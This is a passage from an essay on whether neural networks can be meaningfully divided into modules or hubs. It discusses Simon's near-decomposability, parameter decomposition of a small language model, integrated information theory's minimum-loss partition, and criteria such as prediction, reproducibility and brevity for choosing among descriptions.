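Every row is correct, so calling the network centralized based on the top row does not contradict calling it distributed based on the third. The skeptic's conclusion does not follow from the premises, because the question can still have an answer for each way of dividing the network into parts. But this reply gives no reason to prefer one row to another, so an analyst could pick whichever row suits them.

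### Boundaries that come in degrees

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) offers a way to draw boundaries based on how strongly the parts of a system interact. Simon described a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room soon even out, but differences between rooms last much longer.

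For example, suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each, each cubicle borders one in the other room, and heat passes through a partition 100 times as easily as through the wall between the rooms. If a temperature difference between cubicles in the same room halves every 20 minutes, the difference between the rooms' average temperatures halves about every 33 hours. A table of the heat flow rates, with a row and a column for each cubicle and cubicles from the same room next to each other, has large numbers in square blocks along the diagonal and small numbers everywhere else.

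Simon called a system nearly decomposable if each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. If the rooms of a building are related this way, for example, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the temperature of the whole building. The boundaries between parts can be more or less sharp, and they exist whether or not anyone has labeled the parts.

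This is a good answer to the claim that boundaries must be either marked or imaginary, but it is harder to apply to neural networks. Heat flow is an obvious measure of interaction between rooms, but two groups of neurons can interact strongly on one measure and weakly on another. Sharma and colleagues, for example, found clear blocks in the summed routes from inputs to outputs but not in the weights between hidden neurons. A weak connection can also be essential, like the one-bit exchange in Béna and Goodman's digit task. A transformer processes a token in a fixed number of steps, so it has no obvious equivalent of the long run.

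Simon's method also starts with units that are already defined, which in his example are cubicles. An analyst of a neural network first has to decide whether the units are neurons, directions or something else. Even clear boundaries between modules do not guarantee a center. Rooms around a shared hallway and rooms arranged in a ring can be equally well separated, but only the first arrangement has a hub, which is the hallway.

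### The simplest parts that add up to the weights

Parameter decomposition tries to find the parts without assuming that they are neurons, heads or layers. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treated all of a network's weights as one long vector and split it into a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components. They trained these components to meet three goals:

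- The components add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Each component is as simple as possible, meaning that it involves few directions and few layers.

Together, the goals favor a short description of what the network uses on each input. A component can include weights from anywhere in the network. For example, if neurons across several layers store the fact that the sky is blue, one component could contain all the weights involved. Braun and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of toy network with known mechanisms. It recovered the mechanisms with small errors, even when a mechanism spanned more than one layer.

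The method was hard to scale. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a more scalable version, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) developed further in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* and applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into pieces of the form uvᵀ. Each piece produces an output along the direction u, in proportion to the incoming activation's component along the direction v.

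A separate network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token. Removing any combination of the other pieces, fully or partly, should then leave the model's output unchanged. Two pieces whose effects cancel therefore both count as needed, because removing only one would change the output, even though removing both would not. During training, the method searches for the combinations of removals that damage the output most and adjusts the pieces so that those removals do less damage.

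This requirement rules out a trivial solution that works like a lookup table. In that solution, an analyst invents a separate piece for each input, and that piece produces the right output by itself, so all the others are declared unnecessary for that input. The solution fails because leaving some of the other pieces switched on would usually ruin the output.

The model used about 10,000 pieces in total and an average of 205 per token. The result most relevant to the skeptical argument concerns the model's attention to recent tokens. In the second layer, one of the six heads gave most of its attention to the previous token, but several others also gave it a substantial share, so an analyst who counts heads would call this behavior distributed.

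An attention head weights tokens by comparing a query, computed from the current token, with keys computed from the current and earlier tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix that each spanned several heads. When they removed the interaction between these two pieces, every head that had attended strongly to recent tokens stopped attending to them. An analyst who counts pieces would therefore say the behavior depends on a single pair.

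Counting pieces has an advantage over counting neurons because the result should not change under rotation or splitting. If an engineer rotates the residual stream, the directions each piece reads and writes rotate with it. If the engineer splits one neuron into ten copies, a single piece can write to all ten.

### Does the method find the same parts twice?

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition of the same model from different random starting points. They matched each piece with the most similar piece from another run and scored the similarity, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces. The runs agreed more than chance would predict, but most pieces had no close match. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions.

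The pieces also describe the model incompletely. With only the necessary ones switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 percent of its training. A longer search could still find combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal drastically changed the output. It is unclear how much of this sensitivity an analyst should accept, since demanding complete robustness can exclude decompositions that seem correct. Bushnaq and colleagues also say they have no general measure of how simple a piece is.

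The method also assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and it has nothing to find where that is false. Parameter decomposition leaves the analyst less choice than near-decomposability does, because the parts must add up to the actual weights and pass demanding removal tests. But the analyst must still decide what counts as simple and how much error to allow.

### The cut that loses least

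Integrated information theory is a theory of consciousness, but researchers can use its procedure for dividing up a system without accepting its claims about experience. The procedure cuts the connections between groups of units and measures how much this weakens the system's ability to specify its own past and future states. *PyPhi* (2017), a software package for the theory, tries every way of making the cut and keeps the one that weakens this ability least. *System Integrated Information* (2022) describes this cut as the system's "fault line".

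Choosing the cut with the smallest loss would favor uneven cuts, which typically lose less, as *On a Model for Integrated Information* (2010) notes. The theory therefore compares each loss with the largest loss possible for such a cut. A recent version, in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025), divides each loss by the number of possible connections between the groups.

Suppose that separating one unit from a system of six loses 1 bit, and cutting the system in half loses 1.5 bits. Counting both directions, there are 10 possible connections between one unit and the other five, and 18 between two groups of three. The losses per possible connection are 0.10 and 0.083 bits, so the procedure cuts the system in half. Without the correction for the number of possible connections, it would have separated the single unit.

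This rule can select a single partition, which none of the other replies is guaranteed to do. But a system of 100 units can be divided into two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways, too many to try. In *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2017) found that a much faster search almost always gave the right partition in simulations and in recordings of real neurons, even for versions of the measure where success is not guaranteed.

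Even with a faster search, the analyst must still choose the units. *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (2019) explains that the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the system in space and time and distinguishes the units' states. Integrated information theory requires trying every possible level of detail and keeping the one with the highest integrated information, which is infeasible for any real physical system.

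A more basic problem is that a transformer language model scores zero within a single pass. The theory requires every part of an integrated system to affect the rest and be affected by it, but in a network that only runs forward, no other part of the network affects the first layer. The procedure can therefore separate off the first layer at no loss, but this split does not show which functions belong together. Even a high score would not establish a center, since integration does not require a hub.

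### Different answers at different levels

In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, attention to recent tokens was spread over several heads and also depended on one pair of pieces. Both statements can be true because they describe the same mechanism in different terms. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend keeping such descriptions apart with a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, which distinguishes what a system computes, the procedure and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. For example, a cash register adds numbers, its procedure may be to add decimal digits and carry the one, and its physical parts may be gears or a chip.

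He and colleagues ask whether a representation is localized or distributed at the level of physical parts, so a single step in the procedure could still be spread over many neurons. Their example of a flock of birds also shows how the answer can depend on the level. A flock can move as one, with a common heading, even though no bird leads it and each bird only steers toward the average heading of its neighbors.

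This reply works when the conflicting descriptions belong to different levels. It doesn't help with the neuron that computes either OR or AND, because those are rival accounts of the same procedure. It also doesn't let an analyst choose any higher-level description they like. He and colleagues point out that the levels constrain one another, since the physical parts limit which procedures a system can run. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such limits, a flexible enough map can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

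### Relative but not arbitrary

If a claim is relative to a specification, its truth depends on the analyst's choices. Those choices are not arbitrary if there are reasons to prefer some to others. One important reason to prefer a specification is that it predicts the effects of interventions the analyst did not use to find it.

In the billing network, the results from zeroing neurons correctly predict that the bill will be far too low if the fixed-charge neuron fails. The results from averaging correctly predict that this neuron is useless for explaining why one household pays more than another. Both predictions are correct whatever the user's purpose, but someone who wants to protect the network against faults should use the first specification, and someone who wants to explain differences between bills should use the second.

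Bushnaq and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind on their language model. They found a piece that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed the direction it writes to, to favor the letter "o". As intended, the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. But they say they picked a favorable case, and a small adapter trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

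A good specification should also give similar results when someone repeats the analysis or retrains the network. Descriptions that refer to individual coordinates of the residual stream mostly fail this test, because retraining seems to rotate the stream more or less at random. Descriptions that refer to directions are more likely to carry over to the retrained network if the analyst can first undo that rotation.

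Bushnaq and colleagues found that their method, parameter decomposition, was more consistent than transcoders in how many parts it found but less consistent in which parts it found. Transcoders imitate an MLP block using a large layer of mostly inactive units. A common type of transcoder found much more similar units from one run to the next, with an average similarity of 0.81, compared with about 0.5 for the directions that make up the pieces in parameter decomposition. But the transcoder's units depended on the size of its layer. When the researchers made the layer eight times as large, 57 percent of the units in the smaller transcoder had more than one counterpart in the larger one. When they made eight times as many pieces available to parameter decomposition, the number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

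Short descriptions are also preferable because they are easier to understand and less likely to contain a lookup table. But an analyst can shorten almost any description by accepting more error. The billing network, for example, needed six neurons at a tolerance of 5 percent and only one at 10 percent. Length also depends on what the analyst is describing. Bushnaq and colleagues say they shorten the description of the weights a model uses, although they ultimately want a short description of the computation. Brevity is therefore most useful for choosing between descriptions that predict equally well.

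Several specifications may meet these standards. If some imply that the network has a hub and others do not, there is no further fact about which is right, and the skeptic is correct to that extent. But the specifications may also agree. If every acceptable circuit for a behavior passes through the same hidden neuron, that neuron is a bottleneck for the behavior whichever circuit the analyst prefers. A researcher can therefore test for a hub by checking whether it appears under all the specifications that predict well, without first finding a single correct division of the network.
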